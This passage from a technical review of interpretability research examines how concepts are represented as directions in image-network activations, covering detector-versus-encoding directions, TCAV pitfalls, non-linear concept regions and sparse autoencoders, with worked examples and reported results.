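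The departures from 90 degrees are more informative. With over 217,000 pairs, random directions would have a mean angle within a few hundredths of a degree of 90, so chance does not explain a mean of 85.67. That mean would arise, for example, if every normal in ResNet-18 had a cosine similarity of about 0.27 with one common direction. The largest angles are about what chance would give, but the smallest are far smaller, so at least some pairs of concepts clearly have similar directions.

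Angles also depend on how the channels are scaled and mixed, but separability does not. For example, suppose two detectors have the perpendicular normals (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we replace channel 1 with the sum of both channels, the normals that give the same decisions become (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are 135 degrees apart. Orthogonality is therefore meaningful only if there is a reason to prefer the layer's original channels.

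### Cars, wheels and other correlated concepts

Concepts that tend to occur together are the hardest to fit into a perpendicular basis. A patch that shows a car's wheel is also part of a car, so both detectors should respond to it. Suppose wheel patches are at (1, 0), door patches at (0, 1) and everything else at (0, 0). A "car" detector with the normal (1, 1) and a threshold of 0.5 finds both wheels and doors. Two possible normals for "wheel", also with a threshold of 0.5, give these projections:

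| Patch | Normal (1, 0), 45° from "car" | Normal (1, −1), 90° from "car" |
|---|---|---|
| wheel (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| door (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| other (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| part wheel, part door (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0 |

Both normals separate the first three kinds of patch correctly. But forcing the directions to be perpendicular makes a door count against a wheel, so the perpendicular normal detects "wheel and not door" and misses the wheel in the last row.

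Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 method doesn't handle such pairs. They point out that parts, such as "car door" and "car wheel", do exclude each other. The sparsity loss should also favour a basis of parts, since a separate "car" detector would add another active detector at each wheel. But the method found 248 object detectors and only 21 part detectors in ResNet-18, perhaps because each position in a 7 × 7 grid covers too much of the picture to isolate a part.

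Some correlations come from the pictures and not from the concepts. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied 40 attributes of celebrity portraits, where beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men. Directions fitted separately for such attributes were similar. They therefore fitted all the directions together and added a penalty for every pair that wasn't perpendicular:

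L = L_fit + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Here L_fit measures how well the directions fit the labels, the rows of C are the directions scaled to length 1, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of CCᵀ is the cosine similarity of a pair of directions. Since there are only about 40 concepts and hundreds of dimensions, all the directions can be perpendicular to each other.

In VGG16 and ResNet-18, the directions became almost perfectly perpendicular. On average, they still separated the attributes nearly as well, measured by how often a picture with an attribute scored higher than one without it. Separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". When α was too large, the directions stayed perpendicular but no longer matched their labels.

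That test can't show whether the "necktie" direction had become purer, because neckties and beards are also correlated in the pictures used for scoring. Erogullari and colleagues tested this more directly by stamping a date on 40% of the pictures of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn to use the stamp as a clue. Half of the stamped pictures also contained a white box, compared with 10% of the unstamped ones. When they removed the ordinary "timestamp" direction from the network's activations, accuracy on clean pictures dropped considerably and accuracy on stamped pictures improved only slightly. When they removed the perpendicular direction instead, the network did well on both. So for this artificial correlation, the penalty isolated the concept better.

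Besides penalizing angles, another remedy is to take all the training examples for a direction from one class, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) recommends. A "timestamp" direction fitted only to pictures of blond people can't use hair colour, whereas one fitted to all pictures would mix the stamp with the features that identify the class. This method also leaves the angle between the directions free. But it works only for concepts that vary within a class, so it can't separate "wheel" from "car" if every car in the collection has visible wheels.

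By 2025, Doumanoglou and colleagues had dropped the requirement that directions be perpendicular and made several other changes to their method. In ResNet-18, the new version detected 264 labels with 512 directions, compared with 204 for the natural basis. S² was 37.8, about twice the natural basis's 18.7. At least one detector was on at 86% of positions, compared with 49% for the natural basis, and the average position activated 1.28 detectors. Because they changed several losses at once, the improvement can't be attributed to the angles alone.

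The new method was also tested on artificial activations built from three known concept directions that were not perpendicular. It recovered all three, which no perpendicular basis could have done.

Such sparse bases still have the same difficulty with colours as single channels that are rarely active. If 512 detectors produce 1.28 activations per position, the average detector marks only 0.25% of the area, so its IoU with a typical colour can be at most about 0.03, below the threshold of 0.04. Only one of the 407 detectors that passed this threshold was for a colour.

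## Does the detector point where the network encodes the concept?

The detector's direction usually doesn't match the network's encoding direction exactly. To read a concept, we project an activation vector onto the detector's normal, which is the decoding direction. When the concept becomes stronger, the activation vector moves in the encoding direction. The detector has to separate pictures despite everything else that varies in them, so its normal often tilts away from the encoding direction to cancel out those other variations. The tilt helps when we only want to detect the concept, but it can make the results of methods that move activations along the normal, such as TCAV, misleading.

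### A concept and a distractor

Suppose a layer has two channels, and its activations are

a = s(1, 0) + d(1, 1)

where s is the strength of a concept, such as stripes, and d is the strength of a distractor, which is anything else that changes the activations, such as brightness. Stripes raise only channel 1, so their encoding direction is (1, 0). Brightness raises both channels equally. Take four patches:

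| Patch | s | d | Activations a | a · (1, 0) | a · (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped, dark | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| striped, bright | 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| plain, dark | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| plain, bright | 0 | 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The encoding direction is a poor detector here. The bright plain patch scores higher on it than the dark striped one, so no threshold separates the two groups. The vector (1, −1) separates them perfectly, because subtracting channel 2 cancels the brightness and leaves (s + d) − d = s. Channel 2 doesn't respond to stripes, yet its weight in the detector is as large in magnitude as channel 1's. A large weight in a detector is therefore not evidence that the channel responds to the concept.

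The detector vector (1, −1) is 45 degrees from the encoding direction (1, 0). Adding the detector vector to the activations gives (s + d + 1, d − 1), which raises s by 2 and lowers d by 1. Adding (1, 0) instead raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged.

### From filter to pattern

Haufe and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in linear models of brain recordings. In the literature that followed, the normal w is often called a filter and the encoding direction p a pattern. Doumanoglou and colleagues use their formula for getting from one to the other:

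p = cov[a, z] / var[z]
= Σw / (wᵀΣw)

where z = w · a is the detector's reading and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The formula gives the average change in each channel when the reading rises by 1.

In the example, suppose s and d are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4. The two channels then have variances of 5 and 4 and a covariance of 4. Multiplying their covariance matrix Σ by w = (1, −1) gives (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). Since wᵀΣw is 1, the formula recovers the encoding direction exactly.

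The filter and the pattern point the same way only in special cases, for example when all channels are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Channels in a trained network generally don't meet this condition.

The formula also assumes that the distractor is uncorrelated with the concept. Suppose striped patches tend to be brighter, so that s and d have a covariance of 0.5. The detector (1, −1) still recovers s exactly, but the formula gives (1.5, 0.5), which is 18 degrees from the true encoding direction. This happens because the formula includes any change in the activations that accompanies stripes, whether or not stripes cause it.

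### What goes wrong along the detector

TCAV measures how a class score changes when the activations move a small step along a concept's direction. Suppose the next layer scores three classes with the weights below.

| Class weights | Score in terms of s and d | Sensitivity along (1, −1) | Sensitivity along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | d | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | s + 2d | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | s | 2 | 1 |

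The score with weights (0, 1) doesn't depend on stripes, but its sensitivity along the detector's direction is negative because each step in that direction also reduces brightness. With weights (1, 1), stripes raise the score, but the loss of brightness along the detector's direction hides their effect. Even a perfect detector can therefore make a score appear to depend on stripes when it doesn't, or appear not to when it does.

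Editing has the same problem. Suppose we want to remove the stripes from a patch with s = 3 and d = 1, whose activations are (4, 1). Moving back along the encoding direction gives (1, 1), which has no stripes and the original brightness. Moving back along the detector direction until the detector's output is 0 gives (2.5, 2.5), which also has no stripes, but d has risen from 1 to 2.5.

### Using the difference of means

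Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose replacing the classifier's normal with a pattern, which they call a Pattern-CAV. They fit each channel as a linear function of the concept label t, which gives

p = cov[a, t] / var[t]

For yes-or-no labels, this equals the mean activation vector of the pictures with the concept minus the mean of those without it. For the four patches above, it is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0). Computing it requires no classifier and no choice of settings.

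They also analyse how far a normal tilts when the channels contain independent noise as well as a distractor. If the noise in each channel has variance σ² and the distractor has variance v, their result puts the favoured normal in the example at

(1, −v / (v + σ²))

With v = 4 and σ² = 1, the detector points 39 degrees away from the encoding direction. With σ² = 16, the angle is only 11 degrees, because subtracting channel 2 would add more noise than it removes. The angle is therefore largest when one strong distractor affects several channels together.

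Scaling is another source of error. If we multiply a channel by 10, the encoding direction's entry for that channel grows tenfold, but the normal's entry shrinks tenfold to keep the decisions the same. Suppose both directions start as (1, 1). After scaling channel 1, they are (10, 1) and (0.1, 1), which are 79 degrees apart. Pahde and colleagues prove this for logistic regression without a weight penalty and note that researchers often fit CAVs without first putting the channels on a common scale.

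The test of the directions on images used pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. The pairs came from stamping a date on photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of hands, and generating artificial birds in which a single part, such as the beak or the wings, defines each class. The difference between the two activation vectors in a pair served as the true encoding direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the normal of a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the groups. The SVM normal separated the pictures better, as expected.

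This test favours the difference of means, because averaging the true directions over all pairs also gives a difference of means. It is good evidence that SVM normals diverge from the encoding direction, but weaker evidence that a difference of means would find that direction in ordinary photographs, where pictures with and without a concept differ in many other ways.

The artificial birds also allow a test of TCAV. Each class has one defining part and all other parts are random, so a network can recognise the class only by that part. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the TCAV score was from the neutral value of 0.5. The difference of means gave the maximum distance, 0.5, in all three networks. Classifier normals gave the maximum in ResNet-18 but not in VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. However, this measure ignores the sign, so a direction could also reach the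 maximum if it wrongly showed the defining part counting against its class. For some pictures, the SVM normal for "wing" in VGG16 did give a negative sensitivity.

### Removing an unwanted clue

Pahde and colleagues then used the directions to correct networks that had learned to rely on an artefact. In the training pictures, the date stamp appeared only on melanomas and the extra brightness only in one age group. The team trained each network further with a penalty on the squared sensitivity to the artefact's direction. The table gives accuracy when every test picture contains the artefact. The third column shows the best result from four kinds of linear classifier.

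| Network and artefact | Uncorrected | Best classifier normal | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, brightness | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| ResNet-18, date stamp | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, date stamp | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| ResNet-18, real band-aids | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| EfficientNet-B0, real band-aids | 82% | 82% | 79% |

The difference of means did better than the classifier normals in three of the four tests with artificial artefacts. In VGG16, the share of pixel relevance (a measure of how much each pixel contributed to the prediction) on the date stamp fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 54–60% with the classifier normals. The difference of means didn't help with real band-aids, which seem to have had little influence on these two networks to begin with.

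The correction sometimes lowered accuracy on clean pictures. In ResNet-18, penalising the difference of means for the date stamp reduced it from 84% to 76%, whereas penalising the classifier normals left it at 82% or more. This may be because only melanomas had stamps. If the unstamped pictures came from all classes, the difference of means would also contain features of melanomas, and the penalty would discourage the network from using them.

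Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that classifier normals may be better for detecting whether a concept is present. Concept bottleneck models, for example, rely on this kind of detection, since they convert activations into concept scores and then predict the class from those scores.

### Why the two directions can look alike

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared classifier normals with differences of means for 148 objects in ResNet-50 and found a smaller contrast. With 10 training examples, the two directions were almost identical. With 50, they differed, but their average cosine similarity was still surprisingly high. Images optimised to match the two directions were typically indistinguishable.

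The methods also gave similar TCAV scores when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed them for "dog" and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With every method, moving towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time and those of most other classes close to 50% of the time. The methods differed mostly by a small constant shift, and pooling the activations first made their TCAV scores even more alike.

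The small number of training pictures may explain much of this. The normal of the widest-margin boundary is a weighted sum of the training vectors, with plus signs for pictures that show the concept and minus signs for the others. In a layer with 100,352 dimensions, a few dozen pictures may each differ from the average in a direction almost perpendicular to the others. All pictures are then about equally hard to separate and get similar weights, which makes the weighted sum nearly a difference of means. Gradient descent can add to this effect. In logistic regression with two groups of equal size, its first step from zero weights points exactly along the difference of means.

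A classifier also needs enough examples to show how a distractor varies before its normal can tilt away from that distractor. This would explain why the two directions move apart as the training set grows. Unlike the classifier normals, the differences of means did not become more accurate with more pictures. A single picture of a horse on a beach can shift a classifier's boundary, even though it barely changes the average of 100 horse pictures, most of them on grass.

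The detector and the encoding direction in the striped example give different answers about which classes depend on stripes, even though their cosine similarity is 0.71. Two unrelated directions in 100,352 dimensions would almost never be that similar. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared the two estimates with each other and had no true encoding directions to compare them with, so their result doesn't contradict the one from Pahde and colleagues.

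The measurements also show a weakness of averaging. The difference-of-means directions for different objects had an average cosine similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.09 for classifier normals. With pooled activations, the figures were 0.36 and 0.07. Objects that share a setting, such as a kitchen or a street, probably share part of their mean activations. Subtracting the means cancels distractors unrelated to the concept but not those that tend to appear with it.

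### Learning both directions together

Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) learn a decoding direction and an encoding direction for each concept without using labels. They assume that the activation vector at each position is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by that concept's strength, plus distractors and a constant.

They find the decoding directions much as in their earlier work, by looking for a set of detectors where only a few are on at each position. They compute the encoding directions with the covariance formula, using the detector's reading as z and including only positions where the detector is on.

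This restriction matters for concepts that exclude each other. Suppose channel 1 is the strength of "car" and channel 2 is the strength of "tree". Four car patches are at (3, 0), (5, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 2), and four tree patches are at (0, 3), (0, 5), (2, 3) and (2, 5). Over all eight patches, the formula gives (1, −0.69) for "car", because "tree" is weak where "car" is strong. Over the car patches alone, the two strengths are uncorrelated, and the formula gives the correct direction, (1, 0). It would still give a wrong direction if another concept became stronger along with "car" within the car patches.

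Two further losses connect the directions to each other and to the network. One pushes each detector to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of all other concepts, so that strengthening "tree" doesn't change the "car" detector's output. The other, much like the loss in their 2024 paper, favors directions that leave the network's class prediction uncertain once the activations have moved to every detector's threshold. In one version, the activations can move only along the encoding directions. In the striped example with a threshold of 1, the activations (4, 1) would move to (2, 1), leaving the distractor unchanged.

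Doumanoglou and colleagues tested their method on artificial activations with three known concepts and recovered both the detectors and the encoding directions. Without the loss that pushes detectors to be perpendicular to other concepts' encoding directions, the detectors still found the right patches, but the typical error in their readings rose from 0.06 to 0.31 and the encoding directions were less accurate. A detector can therefore find the right patches even when its readings and the estimated encoding direction are inaccurate. The artificial data followed the method's assumptions, so this test was easier than one on a real network.

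The true directions are unknown in real networks, so they checked indirectly. They gradually changed the pixels of pictures containing a concept to raise the detector's reading, then measured which way the activations moved. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the learned encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement, far more than chance would give in hundreds of dimensions. But 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and pixels optimised for a detector may not change the activations the way a natural change in the concept would.

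With both directions, one can calculate how much a concept at one position contributes to a class score. The encoding direction gives the effect of one unit of the concept on the score, the detector gives the number of units present relative to a reference point, and the contribution is their product. For a picture of a baseball field, the largest positive contributions came from the presence of "batter's box" and "baseball stadium" and the absence of "train" and "forest road". The residual was only 0.28 out of a score of 19.7, but a small residual means little when there are as many directions as channels.

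### Interventions as evidence of use

Changing a network's activations along a direction can show that its output depends on that direction, which a low probe error cannot show. Whether this is evidence that the network uses the concept depends on how well the direction represents the concept.

In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, adding a vector p at every position changes a class score by exactly w_c · p, where w_c is the class's weight vector, so we can calculate the change without running the network. It is harder to show that p is the encoding direction of "road" rather than of something that appears with roads.

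Doumanoglou and colleagues tested their encoding directions by taking a step along each one and checking whether this raised or lowered the probability of a class more consistently than steps in random directions did. The number of directions with a significant effect on at least one class depended on how they trained the directions.

| Network | Directions | Significant, without the uncertainty loss | Significant, with movement along encoding directions |
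|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 448 | 291 | 304 |
| EfficientNet | 1,120 | 93 | 673 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,792 | 370 | 1,353 |

Taking the network's predictions into account therefore helped a lot in two of the three networks, though the versions in the last column also include the loss that separates detectors from other concepts' encoding directions. Averaged over all classes, the easily named learned directions mostly had a slightly less consistent effect than the layer's own channels or its principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that directions that mix several concepts affect more classes than purer ones do. Like the TCAV score, the measure does not account for the size of each effect.

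They also edited ResNet-18's activations for a single picture, which the network had classified as a driveway with 69% confidence. Removing "road" lowered the confidence to 30.5%, and replacing it with "building" changed the answer to "apartment building", with 22% confidence. In a separate edit, removing "building" hardly changed the confidence, but replacing it with "airplane" changed the answer to "runway", with 57% confidence. Each change makes sense, but one picture can't show how often such edits work. The edited activations may also be unlike any that a real photograph produces.

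A stronger test used a small network for recognising chess pieces. Half of the rooks in its training pictures had the word "rook" written in a corner, and the network classified every test picture with this watermark as a rook. Its accuracy was 93% without watermarks and 34% with them. Doumanoglou and colleagues learned six pairs of directions for this network, and one of the detectors detected the watermark. The encoding direction paired with that detector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the difference of means computed from labelled pictures.

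Wherever the detector found a watermark, the researchers moved the activations back along the encoding direction until the reading matched the average for patches without a watermark. Accuracy on watermarked pictures rose to 65%, and accuracy on clean ones fell by only one point. Using the detector's own direction instead did not improve accuracy. Nine of ten random directions didn't help either, but the tenth raised accuracy by 15 points.

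A step of a given length lowers a detector's reading most when it points along the detector's normal. The edit in that direction still failed, so the reading could drop without removing the watermark's effect on the answer, as in the example with stripes and brightness. Even the better edit recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so a single direction at the detected positions did not capture all of the watermark's effect on this network.

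## Is one direction enough for each concept?

One direction is often enough to detect a concept near the top of an image network, but it may not capture everything the network does with that concept. Going from "two" to "three" may move the activations in one direction for handwritten digits and in another for raised fingers. The direction can also change with the layer, the position in the picture, and what else the picture shows. For some concepts, no hyperplane separates the images that show the concept from those that don't, even though the layer holds all the information needed to recognise it.

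### Three meanings of "linear"

When researchers say that a network represents a concept linearly, they may mean any of three properties, which Sonthalia and colleagues distinguish:

- Separability: a hyperplane divides the activations for one value of the concept from those for another.
- Consistent direction: changing only the concept's value always moves the activations in the same direction, though not always by the same amount.
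- Additivity: the change always adds the same vector, so one can represent a combination such as "striped triangle" by adding the vectors for its parts.

Let φ(z) be the activations for one picture and φ(z′) those for a picture that differs only in the concept. A consistent direction v means that

φ(z′) − φ(z) = αv

where the number α can differ between pictures. Additivity requires α to be 1 every time.

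A concept can be separable without having a consistent direction. Take a layer with two channels and four pictures:

| Picture | Activations | Sum of channels |
|---|---|---|
| digit 2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| digit 3 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| two fingers | (0, 1) | 1 |
| three fingers | (0, 4) | 4 |

A threshold of 2.5 on the sum separates the twos from the threes. But going from two to three shifts the digits by (3, 0) and the fingers by (0, 3), which are at right angles. Adding the digits' shift to "two fingers" gives (3, 1), which the probe classifies as a three even though it is far from the activations for three fingers.

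A concept can also have a consistent direction without being additive. Suppose a network's activations are (0, 0) for a plain square, (2, 0) for a plain triangle, (0, 1) for a striped square and (2, 3) for a striped triangle. Adding stripes always moves the activations straight up, but by 1 for squares and 3 for triangles. The vectors from the plain square to the plain triangle and to the striped square add up to (2, 1), but the striped triangle is at (2, 3). Shape has no consistent direction in this example, because changing a square to a triangle adds (2, 0) when the shapes are plain and (2, 2) when they're striped. If both concepts had consistent directions that weren't parallel, the four points would form a parallelogram and the vectors would add up correctly.

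### Does "three" have one direction?

Sonthalia and colleagues tested for consistent directions in the final vectors of 46 vision models. Some had learned from class labels, some from pictures paired with captions, and others from pictures alone. The ten concepts were number, age, type of object, and seven attributes such as cleanliness. Each concept appeared in several visually different groups of pictures, which the researchers call regimes. For number, the regimes were dots, fingers, handwritten digits and computer-generated spheres.

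Real pictures rarely come in pairs where a "two" and a "three" are otherwise identical, so the researchers matched twos with threes within each regime to minimize the total distance between their activation vectors. They averaged the differences between matched vectors to get a direction. The matching doesn't affect this average, which equals the difference between the two groups' means. They then measured the direction's cosine similarity with individual differences in the same regime or another one, using random pairs of pictures as the baseline.

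The table shows how often the similarity was significantly above the baseline for five of the concepts.

| Change | Same regime | Different regimes |
|---|---|---|
| dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| 2 to 3 | 100% | 46.9% |
| dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

Across all ten concepts, the figures were 99.1% and 52.2%. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity. They suggest that a horse keeps its shape in both photographs and sketches, whereas three fingers and the digit 3 look almost nothing alike.

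Beating the baseline is a low bar, however. Within a regime, it requires little more than a reliable difference between the two groups' means. The sizes of the similarities are more informative. For the change from 2 to 3, five of the models gave these values:

| Model | Same regime | Different regimes, where significant | Significant pairs of regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on class labels | 0.45–0.59 | 0.03–0.05 | 4 of 12 |
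| DINOv3 | 0.47–0.61 | 0.08–0.12 | 6 of 12 |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden patches | 0.52–0.67 | 0.30–0.34 | 2 of 12 |
| CLIP, trained on captions | 0.51–0.74 | 0.08–0.29 | 12 of 12 |
| SigLIP, trained on captions | 0.65–0.86 | 0.17–0.54 | 12 of 12 |

All of these values understate the similarity between the directions themselves, because the matched pictures also differ in other ways. Dividing a value for two regimes by the value within the regime being tested roughly corrects for this. In SigLIP, the directions for dots and spheres are then about 45 degrees apart, and those for dots and handwritten digits about 75 degrees. In the transformer trained on class labels, the directions for dots and fingers are about 86 degrees apart, so they are nearly unrelated. Even the most consistent of these models has several related directions for "three".

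This matters to anyone who fits a detector on one kind of picture and uses it on another. Sonthalia and colleagues used the direction from each regime to classify pictures in the others, setting the threshold with five labelled pictures per value. Accuracy was higher in models whose directions agreed better across regimes. Models whose directions were more consistent within regimes also tended to have more consistent directions between regimes. The study did not test additivity.

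### The exclusive-or pattern

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a layer can separate its classes perfectly without separating a concept that several of them share. They use tigers, lions, cows and zebras, which one can place at the corners of a square:

| Animal | Activations | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| tiger | (1, 1) | yes |
| zebra | (0, 0) | yes |
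| lion | (1, 0) | no |
| cow | (0, 1) | no |

A line can cut off any single corner, so a linear last layer can recognise all four animals. But no line separates the striped animals from the others. For any normal vector w, the projections of the tiger and the zebra add up to w₁ + w₂, as do those of the lion and the cow. If both striped animals were above a threshold b and the other two were not, this sum would have to be both more than 2b and at most 2b, which is impossible.

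This is the exclusive-or pattern, named after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. "Not striped" is the exclusive-or of the two channels. The channels still carry the information about stripes in whether they are equal.

The animal example is hypothetical. In a layer with full neural collapse, a hyperplane can separate any group of classes from the rest. The pattern is more plausible in layers with fewer dimensions than classes, or for properties that vary within a class.

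Additivity makes some concepts linearly inseparable. If "red" always adds the vector r and "striped" always adds s, the four combinations are at x (neither), x + r (only red), x + s (only striped) and x + r + s (both). The first and last add up to the same vector as the middle two, so by the same argument as for the animals, no hyperplane can detect "red or striped, but not both", even if one hyperplane detects "red" perfectly and another detects "striped".

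### Regions instead of directions

Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept by a region of activation space, which they call a concept activation region (CAR). It can have a curved boundary and several separate pieces. They measure how close two activation vectors are with a kernel such as

κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ²‖h − h′‖²)

which is 1 when the vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number γ controls how fast it falls. The concept's density at h is the average closeness to examples of the concept minus the average closeness to counterexamples. With γ = 1, the density at the tiger is (1 + e⁻²)/2 − e⁻¹, or about 0.20. The zebra has the same density, and the lion and the cow have −0.20, so the sign identifies the striped animals correctly. The actual region comes from a support vector classifier with this kernel, which uses only the examples that determine the boundary.

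They tested regions on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats, and 200 bird species, using 200 examples and 200 counterexamples per concept. On held-out data, regions were considerably more accurate than hyperplanes, especially in the deepest layers. In the penultimate layer of the bird network, regions averaged about 93% accuracy.

They also define a TCAR score, the share of a class's pictures that fall inside the concept's region. Its correlation with the true share of pictures showing the concept was much higher than that of the TCAV score:

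| Network | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

But this comparison is unfair, because TCAV measures whether moving towards a concept raises a class's score. A network could recognise a species by its beak and ignore its yellow wings, and a low TCAV score for "yellow wings" would then be correct. A fairer comparison for TCAR would be the share of pictures on the positive side of a hyperplane.

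The TCAR score also doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. To find out, Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest following the gradient of the density, which gives a separate direction at each point. In the square of animals, the direction towards "striped" would depend on the starting point.

The main drawback of a flexible probe is that the probe itself may compute the concept. A powerful enough probe could recognise stripes from the raw pixels, so its success in a layer shows only that the layer contains the information. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that could be matched unambiguously to the networks' classes. For digits, one concept was "contains a loop". If the activations form a cluster for each digit, a kernel probe can learn which clusters have loops, even if the network has no representation of loops. It might learn an arbitrary group, such as 1, 4 and 8, just as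 well. Testing the probe on such groups would show how much of its accuracy comes from learning which clusters to group together.

Unlike linear separability, regions depend on the scale of the channels. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that rotating the layer leaves the regions unchanged, but stretching one channel changes the distances and can change the region.

### Layer, position and company

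Even when hyperplanes separate a concept well in several layers, their normals may mean different things. In a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues detected "striped" with over 96% accuracy in every layer they tested. But stripes seemed to count in favour of "tiger" and "leopard" in one late layer, and seemed not to affect these classes in the earlier layers they tested.

Researchers measured how consistently layers agree for 16 concepts and six classes. The agreement score is 1 if all layers agree on whether a concept raises or lowers the class score, 0.5 if three out of four agree, and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.87, and 14% of the agreement scores were 0.5 or lower. Complete disagreement is therefore rare, but one layer can still be misleading.

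Nicolson and colleagues also looked for a vector in a later layer with the same effect as the "striped" vector in an earlier one. They could not find an exact match, even when they optimised the vector directly. The later layer's ordinary "striped" vector came closer than random ones, so the two layers' directions are related but not equivalent.

Reshaping a direction from a flattened layer into the layer's original grid, then measuring its length at each position, shows where in the picture the direction responds. When Nicolson and colleagues used pictures with stripes only on the left, the direction was concentrated on the left. They trained a network to recognise classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, "stripes on the left" had high TCAV scores, while "stripes on the right" often scored no differently from random directions. A single direction for "striped" would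 not have shown this difference.

In a network for diagnosing skin cancer, the direction for dark borders responded mainly to the top edge of the picture. Randomly flipping the training pictures made the probe more accurate but barely reduced this imbalance.

The experiments on concepts that occur together used networks trained on three sets of artificial pictures. In the first, colours and shapes were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle. The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" directions rose across the three sets, and in the third it was almost as high as the similarity between two directions for the same concept. Colours that excluded each other often had negative similarities, so the direction for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

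In a dataset where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". Nicolson and colleagues call this misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, whatever their colour. But the network could still use red as an extra clue for triangles without missing striped triangles of other colours. Showing it striped red squares would be a better test of whether it uses red.

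Shared counterexamples can also make directions similar. In the skin cancer network, the directions for regular and irregular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11, even though the two concepts are opposites. Regular vessels had zero or negative similarity with every other concept. Both probes used the same counterexamples, pictures with neither kind of vessel, and subtracting the same group from two different groups tends to make the two differences similar.

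### More directions than dimensions

A concept may need several directions, and a layer may hold more concepts than it has channels. An orthogonal basis can't allow for this, because it has at most one direction per dimension. A sparse autoencoder can. This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from the list:

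a = ReLU(Wx + b)
x̂ = Va + c

Each entry of a is the output of one neuron, which detects a direction given by a row of W. The neuron adds the matching column of V to the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ a_i, where λ controls how strongly it favours having few active neurons. In a variant called Top-K, only the k largest outputs can stay active.

A layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, but only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. For example, three concepts in two dimensions can have directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each with its own ReLU neuron and no threshold. If only the first concept is present, the projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. If the first two are present, their outputs both drop to 0.5. If all three are present, the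 vectors cancel and every output is zero.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, studied when such neurons can pick out a concept. They treat a concept as a set of examples and compare it with the set of inputs that activate a neuron. Their conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. For a finite set of pictures:

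- One neuron can separate a concept if the convex hull of its examples doesn't touch the convex hull of all the others.
- Several neurons can separate it by all being active together if no other example lies inside the concept's convex hull.

The second condition covers the striped animals. The neurons ReLU(0.5 − x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(0.5 + x₁ − x₂) are both active for tigers and zebras, but one is inactive for lions and the other for cows. Neither neuron detects stripes on its own. If an animal without stripes were at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the tiger and the zebra, no number of neurons that are active for both could separate it from them. These results show what suitable neurons could do, but not whether training produces them.

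Zhang and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv3 vectors for ten ImageNet classes. They ranked neurons by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a neuron responds to most of a class and little else. For tench, a kind of fish, the best ReLU neuron scored 0.45, while a combination of five neurons, all of which had to be active, scored 0.77. When they left tench out of the training pictures, combinations of neurons could still partly detect it.

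Of these ten classes and five categories of text, 13 scored best with several neurons when only ReLU autoencoders were considered. When Top-K autoencoders were included, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single Top-K neuron. But a Top-K neuron is active only when its reading is among the k largest, so the region where it is active also depends on the competing neurons, and the neuron isn't equivalent to one hyperplane.

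Zhang and colleagues studied overlap using artificial points in overlapping clusters. For each cluster, they found the neurons that were active on all of its training points, then the region where all those neurons were active. With about two active neurons per point, 59% of clusters in ReLU autoencoders and 76% in Top-K autoencoders had the same region as another cluster. With about 64 active neurons per point, roughly three quarters of the regions contained no other whole cluster.

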